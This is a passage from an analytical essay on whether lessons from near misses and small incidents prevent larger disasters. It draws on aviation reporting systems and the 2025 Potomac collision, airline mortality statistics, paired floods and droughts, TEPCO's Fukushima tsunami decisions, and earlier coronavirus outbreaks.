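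It is harder to establish whether the method saves lives than whether reviewers agree. The best test would compare deaths at sites that adopt it with deaths at similar sites that still treat all injuries alike. Deaths are too rare for one company to do this alone. Even among the more than 27,000 mines that Yorio and Moore studied, only about 50 a year had a death. A company could get an answer sooner by looking at its total injury rate, but BP relied on that measure and was misled.

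## Airline incidents, near misses and fatal crashes

Commercial aviation is the strongest candidate for an industry that has learned to prevent disasters by studying small events. Fatal crashes are rare, but minor incidents happen every day. Airlines, unions and regulators have spent half a century building ways to report and share these incidents, so an airline can learn from other companies' incidents as well as its own. Applying lessons from minor incidents to crashes is near transfer, since both can begin in the same way, for example with a radio message that a pilot did not hear. The stakes of a crash are higher than those of most workplace accidents but far lower than those of a global catastrophe.

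### From a minor incident to a changed procedure

In April 2024, an airline crew descending towards Reagan National Airport in Washington, DC, received an automatic warning of another aircraft, apparently a helicopter, about 300 feet below them. The pilot who reported the event never saw it, and air traffic controllers had not mentioned it. The crew adjusted their descent and landed normally. The pilot's account appears in *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), the US National Transportation Safety Board's final report on a collision at the same airport nine months later.

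Nobody was hurt in April, so other people could learn from the event only if someone chose to describe it. Pilots may hesitate to report an event because doing so can mean admitting a mistake. This pilot used the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), set up with the space agency NASA in 1976. NASA runs the system to keep reports confidential, and federal rules bar the FAA from using them in enforcement. NASA's analysts screen each report and alert the people responsible to any critical danger. They then merge accounts of the same event, remove identifying details and add the result to a public database.

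Many airlines run similar schemes, in which a committee of managers, union representatives and safety regulators reviews pilots' reports. The airline cannot use a report the committee has accepted to discipline the pilot, but the committee rejects cases of gross negligence, crime or deliberate falsehood. Air traffic controllers have a similar scheme, and a sharing programme matches their reports with those of pilots. A complaint about a missing warning may then reveal that one controller was doing two jobs.

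Flight-data monitoring covers events that nobody reports. Recorders on an airliner store details of the flight, including some collision warnings, and the airline's analysts search the data for signs of danger. PSA Airlines, which flies regional routes for American Airlines, calculates the rate of such events per 10,000 flights to tell whether a problem is growing or the airline is just flying more.

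A single airline may see a hazard so rarely that the cases look like chance, so since 2007 airlines and the government have pooled their data through the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS) programme. An outside contractor, MITRE, removes identifying details, combines the airlines' data with radar and weather records, and returns the results to members. The programme grew from 42 members in 2012 to more than 250 in 2024, including 45 airlines.

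After analysts find a hazard, a panel assesses it and proposes a remedy, such as a new procedure or more training. The airline or the FAA should then watch the data to see whether the events become rarer. Sometimes the information alone prompts a change, as when a helicopter operator near Reagan National changed its procedures after learning that its aircraft had been setting off collision warnings in airliners.

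Collecting reports is easier than deciding which ones matter. A medium-sized or large airline may receive tens of thousands a year, about anything from confused radio call signs to tools missing from a hangar. Carl Macrae, who observed airline safety investigators at work, describes in an LSE magazine how they choose. They have formal tools for scoring the severity and likelihood of each risk but don't much trust them. Instead, they ask how well the airline understands and controls the activity involved, and treat gaps in its knowledge as a warning. They then pass their doubts on to engineers, pilots and executives, who may know more. People could acquire this skill only by handling many small events, so it is a good example of the capacity described in the transfer claim. Macrae's observations can't establish how many crashes the investigators prevent.

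### Fifty years of falling risk

Arnold Barnett, a statistician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), has tracked the risk of dying on a commercial flight since the 1970s. MIT's *Study* (2024) gives worldwide figures from his latest paper. The figures include deliberate attacks as well as accidents.

| Period | Passenger boardings per death |
|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 350,000 |
| 1978–1987 | 750,000 |
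| 1988–1997 | 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million |
| 2008–2017 | 7.9 million |
| 2018–2022 | 13.7 million |

Passengers were about 39 times safer in the last period than in the first. Barnett estimates that the risk has fallen by about 7 per cent a year, which halves it every decade. It is still falling, even though there are now few crashes to learn from.

It is harder to say how much of this improvement came from studying small events. Barnett suggests several causes, including collision-avoidance systems, extensive training and the work of the FAA and NTSB, but his figures do not separate their effects. Some of the improvement came before the reporting systems. The death risk on domestic jet flights in developed countries fell from 1 in 1 million in the 1960s to 1 in 3 million in the 1970s (Barnett, 2007, *Measure for measure*), and NASA received its first reports only in 1976. The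 largest improvement from one decade to the next, nearly threefold, came after 2007, the year ASIAS began. The timing suggests that ASIAS may have helped, but it is a US programme and the figures cover the whole world.

### Airlines with more accidents and fewer deaths

In *Passenger-mortality Risk Estimates Provide Perspectives About Airline Safety* (Flight Safety Foundation, 2000), Barnett and Alexander Wang reported a slight tendency for major US airlines with more incidents to be less dangerous between January 1990 and March 1996. The safety triangle implies the opposite, because it assumes that minor events and disasters rise and fall together.

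They measured danger by the chance that a passenger who picks a flight at random will die on it:

*Q* = *V*/*N*

Here *N* is the number of flights, and *V* is the sum, over all flights, of the proportion of passengers killed. A crash that kills every passenger adds 1 to *V*, however full the aircraft was, and a crash that kills a fifth of them adds 0.2. Suppose four out of 10 million flights end in deaths, and the proportion of passengers killed on those four averages 60 per cent. Then *V* is 2.4 and *Q* is about 1 in 4.2 million.

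Barnett and Wang compared each airline's *Q* with its rate of non-fatal events. The correlation was −0.10 for incidents, −0.21 for incidents and accidents combined, −0.29 for accidents alone and −0.34 for serious accidents. Accidents were events that involved serious injury or substantial damage, and the serious category excluded turbulence and mishaps at the gate. Barnett (1997) had presented these figures earlier in *Up Where We Belong?* and noted that removing the minor events made the count a worse guide to death risk, although most people would expect it to become a better one.

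Chance could easily produce such correlations. The long-established national airlines had only 15 fatal accidents in 44.7 million flights between 1987 and 1996, and their combined *V* was 6.63. USAir accounted for more than half of that, while American and TWA had no passenger deaths on domestic flights. Even so, Barnett and Wang calculated an 11 per cent chance that one airline would have so large a share by luck alone. USAir's death risk was about five times that of the other airlines in this decade, but about a fifth of theirs in the decade before. If an airline's *Q* is mostly luck, any correlation between *Q* and something else will be mostly luck too. With ten airlines, a correlation would have to be stronger than about 0.63, positive or negative, to be statistically significant by the usual test.

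The steady change from −0.10 to −0.34 is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the categories overlap and every correlation uses the same few fatal crashes. The figures show that a passenger could not have picked a safe airline by looking for one with few incidents, but they do not show that having accidents makes an airline safer.

Differences in reporting may explain part of the result. An airline whose staff trust the reporting system will record more incidents than one whose staff keep quiet, and may also be safer. Reporting and safety could also improve together across the whole industry over time. Barnett and Wang note that major US airlines reported incidents and accidents at twice the rate in the mid-1980s as in the early 1970s, although passengers' risk of death had fallen by two-thirds. But this explanation works best for incidents, which are much easier to leave out of the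 records than a badly damaged aircraft, and the correlation was weakest for incidents.

Barnett offers an explanation that fits serious accidents better. In 1983, an Air Canada Boeing 767 ran out of fuel at cruising altitude, and its pilots landed it on an abandoned airstrip in Manitoba without any deaths. The event counts as an accident, yet it is also evidence of skilled flying. Suppose an airline has *m* dangerous emergencies per million flights, and its crews bring a proportion *s* of them to an end without deaths. Then

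non-fatal accidents = *ms*

fatal accidents = *m*(1 − *s*)

Fatal and non-fatal accident rates rise together if airlines differ mainly in how many emergencies they have, but move in opposite directions if airlines differ mainly in how well they handle them. For example, if two airlines have the same number of emergencies, one that prevents deaths in nine out of ten will have more non-fatal accidents than one that does so in eight out of ten, but half as many fatal ones. No one has separately measured how many emergencies these airlines have and how well they handle them, so this remains a possibility.

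Comparing airlines may also miss where most of the learning happens. Between 1987 and 1996, the death risk on domestic jet flights was 16 times higher for airlines based in developing countries than for those based in rich ones. On routes between the two groups of countries, however, airlines from both had the same risk, about 1 in 600,000. Barnett and Wang concluded that the flying environment might matter more than the airline. Airports and air traffic control serve every airline that uses them, so improving them makes all those airlines safer.

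Airlines with many minor accidents may also have learned from them and so avoided fatal ones. This is the transfer claim, and the correlations are compatible with it. But researchers cannot distinguish learning from luck, honest reporting or better pilots by comparing airlines only once. They have to follow each airline over time.

### What airlines learned from

Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016), in *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near‐Misses*, did this for US commercial airlines from 1990 to 2007. They used a method called fixed-effects Poisson regression, which is suited to counts of rare events. In outline, the model is

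ln(*λ*) = *a*ᵢ + *hX*

where *λ* is the number of harmful events expected at airline *i*, *X* is a measure of earlier experience, and *a*ᵢ is a constant for that airline. Experience is followed by improvement if *h* is negative. The constant absorbs any lasting difference between airlines, such as wealth or a good safety department, so the method compares each airline with its own record. This removes much of the distortion from general quality, but not all of it, because a new management team could improve both reporting and safety at the same time.

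Airlines improved after their own accidents and after accidents at other airlines. The improvement after other airlines' accidents can't be explained as a return to normal after an unlucky year, which would usually happen even if an airline learned nothing. Airlines also improved after near misses, but only when there were obvious signs of serious danger.

Madsen explained the difference in Georgetown University's *U.S. Airlines Learning from Accident Close Calls, But They Can Try Harder*. Airlines learned from near misses of a recognised type that was already known to have caused accidents. This is good evidence that lessons from small events carry over to large ones of a familiar kind. It is much less encouraging about unprecedented events, because people have no earlier disaster from which to learn which near misses matter.

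The crash of Southwest Airlines Flight 1455 shows how people can miss a danger that has not yet hurt anyone. On 5 March 2000, its pilots approached Burbank airport in California too steeply and too fast, in a manoeuvre known as a "slam dunk". The aircraft ran off the end of a short runway, broke through a metal fence, crossed a street and stopped near a petrol station. Such approaches had worked before, and each success made the next seem more normal. These successes were weak evidence of safety, because even if each approach had a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending in a crash, pilots would complete a hundred in a row safely about nine times out of ten.

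Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley have also studied this false reassurance in experiments. They found that people who learn of a near miss often judge the risk to be lower than before and choose the riskier option. People tend to count the event as a success because it ended well, even though that was partly luck. Madsen and colleagues argue that organisations do the same, turning the practices that seem to have worked into routines and no longer looking for ways to improve them. The airline results suggest that obvious danger can overcome this tendency, since the near misses that led to improvement were the ones with a visible link to past crashes.

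Even careful analysts can find it hard to tell whether a near miss is a warning or a success. Georgetown University describes a month of surveillance data on aircraft moving around four airports. No aircraft collided on a taxiway, but some came within three seconds of a possible collision 21 times in Atlanta, 8 times at Kennedy airport in New York, 6 times in Minneapolis and 5 times in Memphis. Madsen and colleagues ask whether Atlanta was closer to disaster or simply better at handling aircraft in tight spaces. The answer depends partly on traffic. Atlanta had about 8 such events for every 100,000 encounters between aircraft and Memphis had about 30, although the Memphis rate rests on only five events. These rates still do not show whether skill or luck kept the aircraft apart.

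### The collision near Reagan National Airport

On the night of 29 January 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter collided with a PSA airliner over the Potomac River, half a mile from Reagan National Airport. All 67 people on the two aircraft died. The collision was the deadliest US aviation accident since November 2001, according to the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026).

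The helicopter was following Route 4, a charted path along the river's east bank with a maximum altitude of 200 feet. The route passed beneath the approach to runway 33. A helicopter at 200 feet over the riverbank would have been only about 75 feet below an airliner on the normal descent path, and closer if it flew further out over the water. Controllers relied on visual separation, in which pilots say they can see the other aircraft and take responsibility for avoiding it. The helicopter crew said so twice that night, but had probably not identified the right aircraft. The controller told them to pass behind the airliner, but they did not hear this because one of them had briefly pressed a transmit button. The aircraft collided at about 278 feet.

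After the accident, NTSB gathered the earlier evidence of close encounters between helicopters and airliners near the airport.

| Type of record | Period | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|
| Pilots' reports to airlines | February 2020–October 2024 | 85 |
| Controllers' voluntary reports | January 2011–August 2023 | 26 |
| Controllers' mandatory reports | March 2013–March 2024 | 90 |
| Radar: within 1 nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically | October 2021–December 2024 | 15,214 |
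| Radar: within 1,500 feet sideways and 200 feet vertically | October 2021–December 2024 | 85 |
| Radar: within 500 feet, helicopters on Routes 1 and 4 only | January 2018–February 2025 | 348 |
| Army near-miss reports | October 2019–February 2025 | 0 |

These numbers overlap, and the largest is less alarming than it seems because it amounts to 1.6 per cent of commercial take-offs and landings, and in many cases the pilots may have been watching each other and keeping a distance they considered safe. Part of the problem was that radar records do not show whether anyone was using visual separation, so an encounter that ended safely could be mistaken for evidence that the method worked.

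The FAA had most of this information but had not used it to measure the risk. Nobody routinely counted how often aircraft came close to each other, and the agency had no standard definition of "too close". One automated system flagged 874 potentially risky encounters around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025. FAA reviewers classified none of them as a near collision, even though pilots and controllers were reporting close calls in the same period. The reviewers mostly checked whether anyone had broken a rule, so they could miss encounters that were dangerous but within the rules.

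Some of the statistics were misleadingly reassuring. Airliners near Reagan National received 13.9 of the most urgent collision warnings, which tell pilots to climb or descend, for every 10,000 flights. The national average was 21.7, and the airport ranked 114th out of 257. But the equipment does not issue these warnings to an airliner descending below 900 feet, because too many would be false alarms. ASIAS analysts had noticed some risk near two bridges further from the airport, but could not see the pattern closer in, where the aircraft were lower. The FAA's wider analyses also combined all of an airport's traffic, which hid the danger that helicopters posed.

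The Army knew even less. It had no flight-data monitoring for its helicopters, although defence department policy required it, and an Army official testified that the department had refused to fund it. Radar data show that about half of the 523 helicopter flights along the relevant stretch of Route 4 in the 13 months before the crash exceeded the altitude limit at some point. Army pilots rarely used their own reporting system, and helicopter operators in general were not told when their aircraft had triggered a warning in an airliner. Many Army pilots believed they were safe below 200 feet. One had flown Route 4 about two hundred times and had met traffic landing on runway 33 fewer than ten times, and controllers had told him to wait each time. The possibility of a conflict had "never even crossed his mind".

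All of this looks clearer in hindsight than it did at the time. More than a hundred airports had higher rates of urgent warnings, and investigators have not examined them in the same detail. However, some controllers at Reagan National did identify the danger in advance. After a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in 2013, they formed a working group and proposed moving Route 4 away from the runway 33 approach. One member recalled hearing that the route had to stay for security or continuity of government. The evidence for the proposal comes from members' recollections, because the NTSB could not obtain any documents about it.

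The evidence for their next attempt is stronger. In 2022, after reviewing the automated reports, the group proposed marking three "hotspots" on the helicopter chart, one of them at the place where the aircraft collided at least two years later. An FAA official confirmed that her office had received the request in 2023. The office rejected the hotspots because its rules reserved that term for dangers on the ground. The controllers had learned from small events what the transfer claim says people can learn, but they had no power to change the chart.

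People with more authority missed other chances to notice the problem. FAA rules required an annual review of the helicopter chart, but the agency could not produce records of any. In 2022 it introduced a process for analysing patterns across many encounters, then suspended it after three months to revise it. A former specialist at the tower said that managers often discouraged reports because the reports made the facility "look bad", and that she had suffered retaliation for raising concerns. Other controllers said they felt comfortable reporting, so fear was probably not the whole explanation. Staff had also grown used to coping with heavy traffic, an attitude they called "make it work". Their skill at handling busy shifts may have made it easier for managers to leave the underlying problem alone.

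The chart was the result of an earlier near miss. In the 1980s, controllers cleared a Boeing 727 and a helicopter to take off from Reagan National at about the same time, and the pilots avoided a collision only by reacting quickly. The NTSB recommended a published chart of helicopter routes, and the first edition appeared in 1986. The routes changed little afterwards, while airline flights grew from about 175,000 in 1991 to 294,000 in 2024. The chart was a good response to the near miss, but it contributed to a disaster because nobody kept checking whether it still suited the traffic.

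The FAA acted quickly after people died. In March 2025, it removed the dangerous part of Route 4 from the chart. Controllers had reportedly been requesting this change since 2013. The FAA also began using the radar data to look for similar conflicts at other airports. This fits the finding by Madsen and colleagues that accidents prompt learning more reliably than near misses do, although they studied airlines, not regulators.

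The NTSB then recommended a standard definition of a close encounter, a public database of such events, and prompt notification of everyone involved. It also called for cockpit equipment that shows pilots where nearby aircraft are. The board judged 11 of the FAA's 33 responses unacceptable, including the one on this equipment, according to Airways Magazine's *NTSB Rejects FAA Responses to 11 of 33 DCA Crash Safety Recommendations*. *A passenger jet that came too close to Trump’s Marine One helicopter* (Skores, 2026) reported that aircraft around the airport were still getting too close to each other in the summer of 2026.

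## Floods, droughts and Fukushima: defences sized to the last event

Floods, droughts and earthquakes are natural, but people defend against them with technology such as levees, reservoirs, storm drains and the sea walls of power stations. These hazards are useful for testing the transfer claim because they often strike the same place twice. Researchers can compare the damage from two floods and see what the authorities changed in between. Heavy rain falls on towns however well they are run, so the size of the second flood has little to do with the quality of local government. This removes part of the difficulty in comparing mines or airlines, where an organisation's general quality can affect both its experience and its results.

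These are tests of near transfer, which should be easier than far transfer. But the first event was not always low-stakes. In one pair below, it was a flood in Jakarta that killed 79 people.

### Forty-five places hit twice

Kreibich, Van Loon and colleagues (2022), in *The challenge of unprecedented floods and droughts in risk management*, compared 26 pairs of floods and 19 pairs of droughts from around the world. The two events in each pair struck the same area, on average 16 years apart. The researchers scored the change in impact between the two events, including deaths (for floods only), damage and disruption. They also scored changes in hazard, exposure and vulnerability, the three factors that Liu and colleagues multiply together for existential risk. Here hazard means the severity of the event, such as the depth of rain or the length of a drought, and exposure means the people and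 property in its path. Another score covered changes in management shortcomings, such as problems with levees or poorly run warning schemes. Every score ran from −2 for a large decrease to +2 for a large increase, and a change of more than about 50 per cent usually counted as large.

Management shortcomings decreased in 71 per cent of the pairs and vulnerability in 80 per cent. Kreibich and colleagues take this as a sign that societies learn from extreme events, and some of their cases support that conclusion. After the 2007 flood, Jakarta gained flood-risk maps and emergency training, and Indonesia set up a national disaster agency. The next large flood, in 2013, killed 38 people and did €0.76 billion of damage, compared with €1.3 billion in 2007. But the 2013 flood was also smaller, with a return period of 30 years (a 1 in 30 chance of a flood at least that large in any year), compared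 with 50 years for the 2007 flood.

The Piura region of Peru is a somewhat clearer case. Between the floods of 1998 and 2017, it gained better forecasts, evacuation exercises and new disaster agencies. Peak flow was 18 per cent lower in the second flood, but deaths fell by 57 per cent, from 366 to 159, even as the population grew.

Some of the improvement would probably have happened without the first event. Kreibich and colleagues cite estimates that human vulnerability fell about 6.5-fold worldwide between the 1980s and 2007–2016, and economic vulnerability about fivefold. Places that escaped the first flood might also have become less vulnerable, but the study includes none for comparison.

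In 18 pairs, the second event was more hazardous than the first. The published totals are enough to separate these pairs by how much worse the second event was.

| Second event | Pairs | Impact fell | Impact unchanged | Impact rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Somewhat more hazardous (+1) | 11 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Much more hazardous (+2) | 7 | 0 | 1 | 6 |

Kreibich and colleagues call the seven events in the bottom row unprecedented because they assume residents had probably never experienced anything like them. The contrast between the rows is suggestive, but the numbers are small. If it made no difference how much worse the second event was, chance would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in nine.

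People may have learned from the first event even where the second had a larger impact. In eight of the 11 pairs where a more hazardous event had a larger impact, vulnerability had fallen slightly. The first event may have left these places better prepared than they would otherwise have been, but not enough to offset the greater severity of the second. This is compatible with the weak reading of the transfer claim, that practice helps somewhat, but it counts against the view that practice on moderate events is sufficient protection against extreme ones.

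Learning also seems to have helped less with droughts. For floods, falling vulnerability went with falling impact (a correlation of 0.60), but for droughts the researchers found no significant link. They suggest that measures that protect one group can hurt another, as when farmers irrigate crops with water that a city will need for drinking.

All these scores are based on expert judgement. One member of a core group proposed them from a detailed report on both events, a second member checked them, and the group then discussed all the pairs together before the reports' authors reviewed the results. The judges knew how much damage each event had done, which may have influenced how they rated its severity and management. Kreibich and colleagues repeated their correlations a thousand times on random samples of four-fifths of the pairs, and the pattern held. A few odd cases are therefore unlikely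 to have produced the correlations, but this test could not reveal a bias that all the judges shared.

### Where defences stop working

One of the seven unprecedented events was a 2014 flood in Malmö, Sweden. An earlier flood there, caused by rain with an average return period of 24 years, had done about €6 million of damage. The 2014 storm, with an average return period of 135 years, overwhelmed the sewers, which carried both sewage and rainwater in the densest districts, and flooded basements across the city. It did about €66 million of damage, 11 times as much as the earlier flood, although the storm was not 11 times as large.

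Damage can rise this steeply because many defences have a design limit, the largest event they can handle. If *d* is the design limit and *h* is the size of the event, then roughly

damage = 0 when *h* ≤ *d*

damage = *L*(*h*) when *h* > *d*

where *L*(*h*) is what an event of that size does to an unprotected place. Real defences are less absolute, since an overfull sewer still carries some water away. But the formula shows why success below the limit is a poor guide to what happens above it. A levee that holds back twenty small floods has demonstrated only that *d* was higher than all of them, and the people behind it have had no practice in coping with water that comes over the top. The risk also accumulates. A levee that can just contain the 100-year flood has a 1 per cent chance of overflowing in any one year and about a 40 per cent chance of doing so at least once in fifty.

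Cape Town reached a similar limit. After a two-year drought in 2003–2004, the city's water system gained a new dam, and officials developed water restrictions, higher tariffs and publicity campaigns. The drought that began in 2015 lasted four years, nearly emptied the city's water reserves and caused direct costs of about €180 million.

A more hazardous event had a smaller impact in only two of the 18 pairs. Heavy rain in Barcelona caused €33.6 million of damage in 1995 but only €3.5 million in 2018. In between, the city spent about €136 million on structures such as sewers. It also gained better weather radar and a system that controls the drains in real time using rain gauges and water levels. On the Danube in Germany and Austria, the peak flow at one gauge was 31 per cent higher in 2013 than in 2002, but damage fell from €4 billion to €2.32 billion. Governments there had spent around €3.6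 billion on flood management, including new building codes, better forecasts and closer cooperation across borders.

The Danube result is more convincing than the Barcelona one. Barcelona's second storm, in 2018, brought more rain than the first, 45 millimetres against 38, but over 21 hours instead of four. Its average intensity was less than a quarter of the first storm's, and how well drains cope depends heavily on intensity. The second storm may have included short bursts of heavier rain, but it is doubtful whether it was the harder test.

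If the saving is simply the difference in damage between the two floods, neither place recovered its spending in the second flood alone. This comparison understates the benefit on the Danube, because the larger flood would probably have cost more than €4 billion without the new measures, which should also help in later floods. Still, both successes required large budgets and new institutions as well as the experience of a flood, and in both cases the second flood was only somewhat more hazardous than the first.

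### The levee effect

Protection can also increase the amount there is to lose. When a levee keeps a flood plain dry, people build on it, and when a reservoir ends water shortages, farmers plant thirstier crops. Researchers call the first of these the levee effect. If *p* is the chance of a damaging flood in any year and *D* is the damage it does, the expected annual loss is

*E* = *pD*

Suppose a town has a 1 in 20 chance each year of a flood that would cost €10 million, so its expected loss is €500,000 a year. A levee cuts the chance to 1 in 100 and the expected loss to €100,000. If people then build more because the town is safer, and a flood would now cost €50 million, the expected loss returns to €500,000, with floods that are less frequent but five times as costly.

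*Increasing river floods* (Blöschl, Gaál and colleagues, 2015) describes a simulation of this process in an imaginary city over two centuries. Its equations link wealth, flood protection, damage, planning and awareness of risk. The city builds levees around year 50, and damage falls. From year 80 to year 130, no flood rises above the levees, and citizens forget the danger and settle close to the river. When large floods return, they do more damage than in a simulation without levees. The modellers assumed that awareness fades, so the simulation shows only that false reassurance could outweigh the benefit of protection, not how often it does.

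In the study by Kreibich and colleagues, exposure rose in 12 of the 13 pairs where impact rose. The levee effect could explain only part of that increase, because a bigger flood covers more land and therefore reaches more people even if nobody has moved.

Preparing for one danger can also make another worse in more direct ways. Blöschl and colleagues mention a dam that failed because its managers, fearing sabotage, had blocked the flood gates and could not open them.

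### Records that are too short

Engineers often choose a design limit by fitting a statistical curve to past measurements and extending it to rarer events. Kelder, Heinrich and colleagues (2025) write in *How to stop being surprised by unprecedented weather* that a few decades of measurements can lead engineers to underestimate extremes, and even make an unprecedented event look impossible. Older evidence can correct the mistake. The river Ahr in Germany, which flooded severely in 2021, also had extreme floods in 1804 and 1910.

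Planners can also learn from disasters elsewhere. After the 2021 floods, researchers worked out what the same rain would have done had it fallen on different parts of the Netherlands. This approach treats a neighbour's disaster as a near miss, which assumes that the same event could have happened somewhere else. In 2008, the operator of a Japanese nuclear plant had to decide whether to make such an assumption.

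### Two lessons at one company

On 11 March 2011, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake sent a tsunami into Fukushima Daiichi, a nuclear power station that the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) ran on Japan's Pacific coast. The station lost almost all its power and could not cool its reactors. Three reactor buildings exploded, and more than 110,000 people left their homes. The harm was regional, far short of a global catastrophe but much greater than that of a refinery fire or an air crash.

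TEPCO had been through a smaller emergency less than four years before Fukushima. On 16 July 2007, a magnitude 6.8 earthquake struck about 16 kilometres from its Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant, according to TEPCO's *Measures Implemented from the Chuetsu-Oki Earthquake*. The ground shook harder than the plant's designers had assumed. The running reactors shut down safely, but staff could not enter many of the buildings.

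TEPCO responded by building emergency centres that could survive a stronger earthquake. It says each one stands on rubber or another flexible material that absorbs shaking, and has its own communications and power supply. The first opened at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa in January 2010, and Fukushima Daiichi's followed in July, eight months before the tsunami.

In 2011, the people managing the accident at the site worked from this building. A comparison with the government's local emergency centre, about five kilometres away, suggests how important it was. That centre lost power and telecommunications and ran short of food, water and fuel, according to the Investigation Committee on the Accident at the Fukushima Nuclear Power Stations' *Executive Summary of the Interim Report* (2011). It had no filters to keep out radioactive particles, although another ministry had pointed out this weakness in 2009,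 and its staff eventually had to leave. Its planners had not considered that an earthquake and a nuclear accident might happen together, whereas TEPCO had experienced an earthquake at a nuclear plant and built its centre to withstand one. The comparison is imperfect because the two centres differed in other ways, but there are few cases in industrial safety where a useful piece of equipment can be traced so directly to an earlier and smaller event.

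The new building could not make up for gaps in knowledge. The 10-year Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident (2026) reports that operators in Unit 1's control room suspected that an emergency cooling system had stopped working, but that this did not reach the emergency headquarters as the control room's shared opinion. The government's Investigation Committee found that headquarters staff had many other chances to notice the failure but did not understand the system well enough to do so. Their mistake delayed pumping water into the reactor.

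Training had similar limits. TEPCO ran regular firefighting exercises and nuclear accident simulations, but nobody had prepared a procedure for cooling a reactor with fire engines, which staff had to do in 2011. At Unit 3, operators switched off a cooling system at 2.42 a.m. on 13 March because they were worried about how well it was working. Water from other sources did not reach the reactor until 9.25 a.m.

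### A sea wall for the wrong wave

TEPCO learned much less about tsunamis. Its *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Analysis Report* (2012) compares the tsunami heights that engineers had assumed at four power stations with the heights reached in 2011.

| Power station | Earliest assumption | Estimate in 2002 | Tsunami in 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fukushima Daiichi | 3.1 m | 5.7 m | 13.1 m |
| Fukushima Daini | 3.1 m | 5.2 m | 9.1 m |
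| Onagawa | 2–3 m | 13.6 m | 13.8 m |
| Tokai Daini | 3.2 m | 4.9 m | 5.4 m |

The heights for Tokai Daini are measured from average sea level in Tokyo Bay, and the others from a reference level about 0.7 metres lower. At Fukushima Daiichi, the main buildings of Units 1 to 4 stood on ground at 10 metres, and water piled up around them to between 11.5 and 15.5 metres.

The first estimate of tsunami height for Fukushima Daiichi came from the highest water level at a nearby port after the 1960 Chile earthquake, only a few years before the plant was licensed. In 2002, TEPCO adopted a method from the Japan Society of Civil Engineers that uses many variations on possible earthquakes to produce an estimate, on average twice the height of the largest historical tsunami. TEPCO's staff considered this a generous margin, but the method used only tsunamis with reliable records, so the estimate could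 still be low if those tsunamis were small. TEPCO raised its pumps by 20 centimetres, and in 2009 it increased the estimate to 6.1 metres.

Onagawa's operator also planned from past events, but its coast, further north, had a history of much larger tsunamis. By 1987 the operator assumed a tsunami height of 9.1 metres, based on one in 1611. At Tokai Daini, the operator raised the walls around its pumps after a new calculation in 2007. The 2011 tsunami was about half a metre higher than the operator's 2002 estimate, so this ordinary review may have made a real difference.

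The 2007 earthquake also seems to have delayed a review of tsunamis at Fukushima. In 2006, the regulator had told companies to recheck their plants against new earthquake guidelines. TEPCO planned to finish rechecking Fukushima Daiichi in June 2009 and to cover tsunamis in its final report. After the earthquake at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, the regulator ordered companies to take account of what they had learned about shaking. This required more geological surveys, and every company needed the same few specialists at once. TEPCO released interim reports on shaking first. By December 2010, it expected to submit the final report between 2011 and about 2015.

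This is some of the best evidence that work on one danger can divert attention from another, but it comes from TEPCO, which submitted its report late and had an interest in blaming circumstances. Submitting the report on time might not have helped much, because the estimate of 6.1 metres came from TEPCO's work on that report.

TEPCO did have a much higher figure. In 2002, a government research body warned that a large earthquake could happen anywhere along the offshore trench, including the part near Fukushima, where none was on record. In 2008, company engineers simulated such an earthquake by taking a model of one that had struck further north and moving it to Fukushima. They calculated that water could reach 15.7 metres at the site. A separate calculation, based on a tsunami in the year 869, gave about 9 metres.

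On 31 July 2008, the engineers presented the higher estimate to two senior managers, Sakae Muto and Masao Yoshida. An offshore breakwater, one possible defence, would have cost tens of billions of yen and taken about four years to build. The managers decided to keep the existing estimate and asked the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to study the matter. TEPCO argues that experts disagreed, that nobody had established a model for earthquakes in that area, and that even the government body had not predicted an earthquake as large as the one in 2011. The last point is true, but the engineers had reached their estimate of 15.7 metres by assuming a far smaller earthquake.

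A breakwater begun that summer would not have been ready by March 2011, but cheaper preparations might have been. The Investigation Committee found that TEPCO had no manuals, training or stocks of equipment for a complete loss of power. Flooding could cause such a loss by disabling many safety systems at once, but the company's planning for severe accidents covered only internal causes such as mechanical failure and human error.

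After water entered the Blayais nuclear plant in France in 1999, European countries significantly strengthened their plants against extreme natural events, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2012). Japanese companies knew about this, and Carnegie argues that TEPCO could and should have upgraded Fukushima Daiichi. Blayais shows that a much less serious flood can prompt protection against larger ones, although no tsunami has tested the European upgrades.

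TEPCO acted on the emergency its own staff had lived through but postponed a decision on one known only from calculations. Kreibich and colleagues describe the same tendency among flood managers, who usually act after a disaster and give great weight to events they have experienced themselves. The Investigation Committee identified other obstacles, including a weak regulator and poor cooperation between specialists. It also noted that people may see any new safety measure as an admission that the old ones were inadequate, which makes it awkward for a company to improve a plant it has always described as safe.

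## SARS, MERS, swine flu and COVID-19

When COVID-19 began to spread in January 2020, some governments had already fought a smaller outbreak of a similar disease. Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) infected about 8,000 people in 2002 and 2003, mostly in East Asia, and killed 774 of them. Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS) caused an outbreak in South Korea in 2015. Coronaviruses cause all three diseases, so applying lessons from SARS or MERS to COVID-19 is near transfer. But COVID-19 was a far larger event, with more than 6 million officially recorded deaths by August 2022.

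Outbreaks allow a comparison that is hard to find elsewhere, because nearly every country faced COVID-19 within a few months and only some had practised on an earlier outbreak. The match is imperfect, since an outbreak is not in itself a technology risk and SARS, which killed about one in ten people known to have caught it, was not low-stakes. Chance partly decided which countries had practised. A traveller returning from Hong Kong brought SARS to Singapore, and a single imported case started South Korea's MERS outbreak. As with the paired floods, where these outbreaks struck had little to do with how well a place was governed. But SARS mostly reached places near China or with busy airports, which complicates the comparison.

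### South Korea after MERS

South Korea's MERS outbreak reached 186 cases and 36 deaths, the most outside the Middle East, according to *Steering the Private Sector in COVID-19 Diagnostic Test Kit Development*. The country's disease regulations did not yet list MERS when doctors confirmed the first cases. Government auditors found that officials had begun investigating too late and stopped too early, according to *Infectious disease-related laws*.

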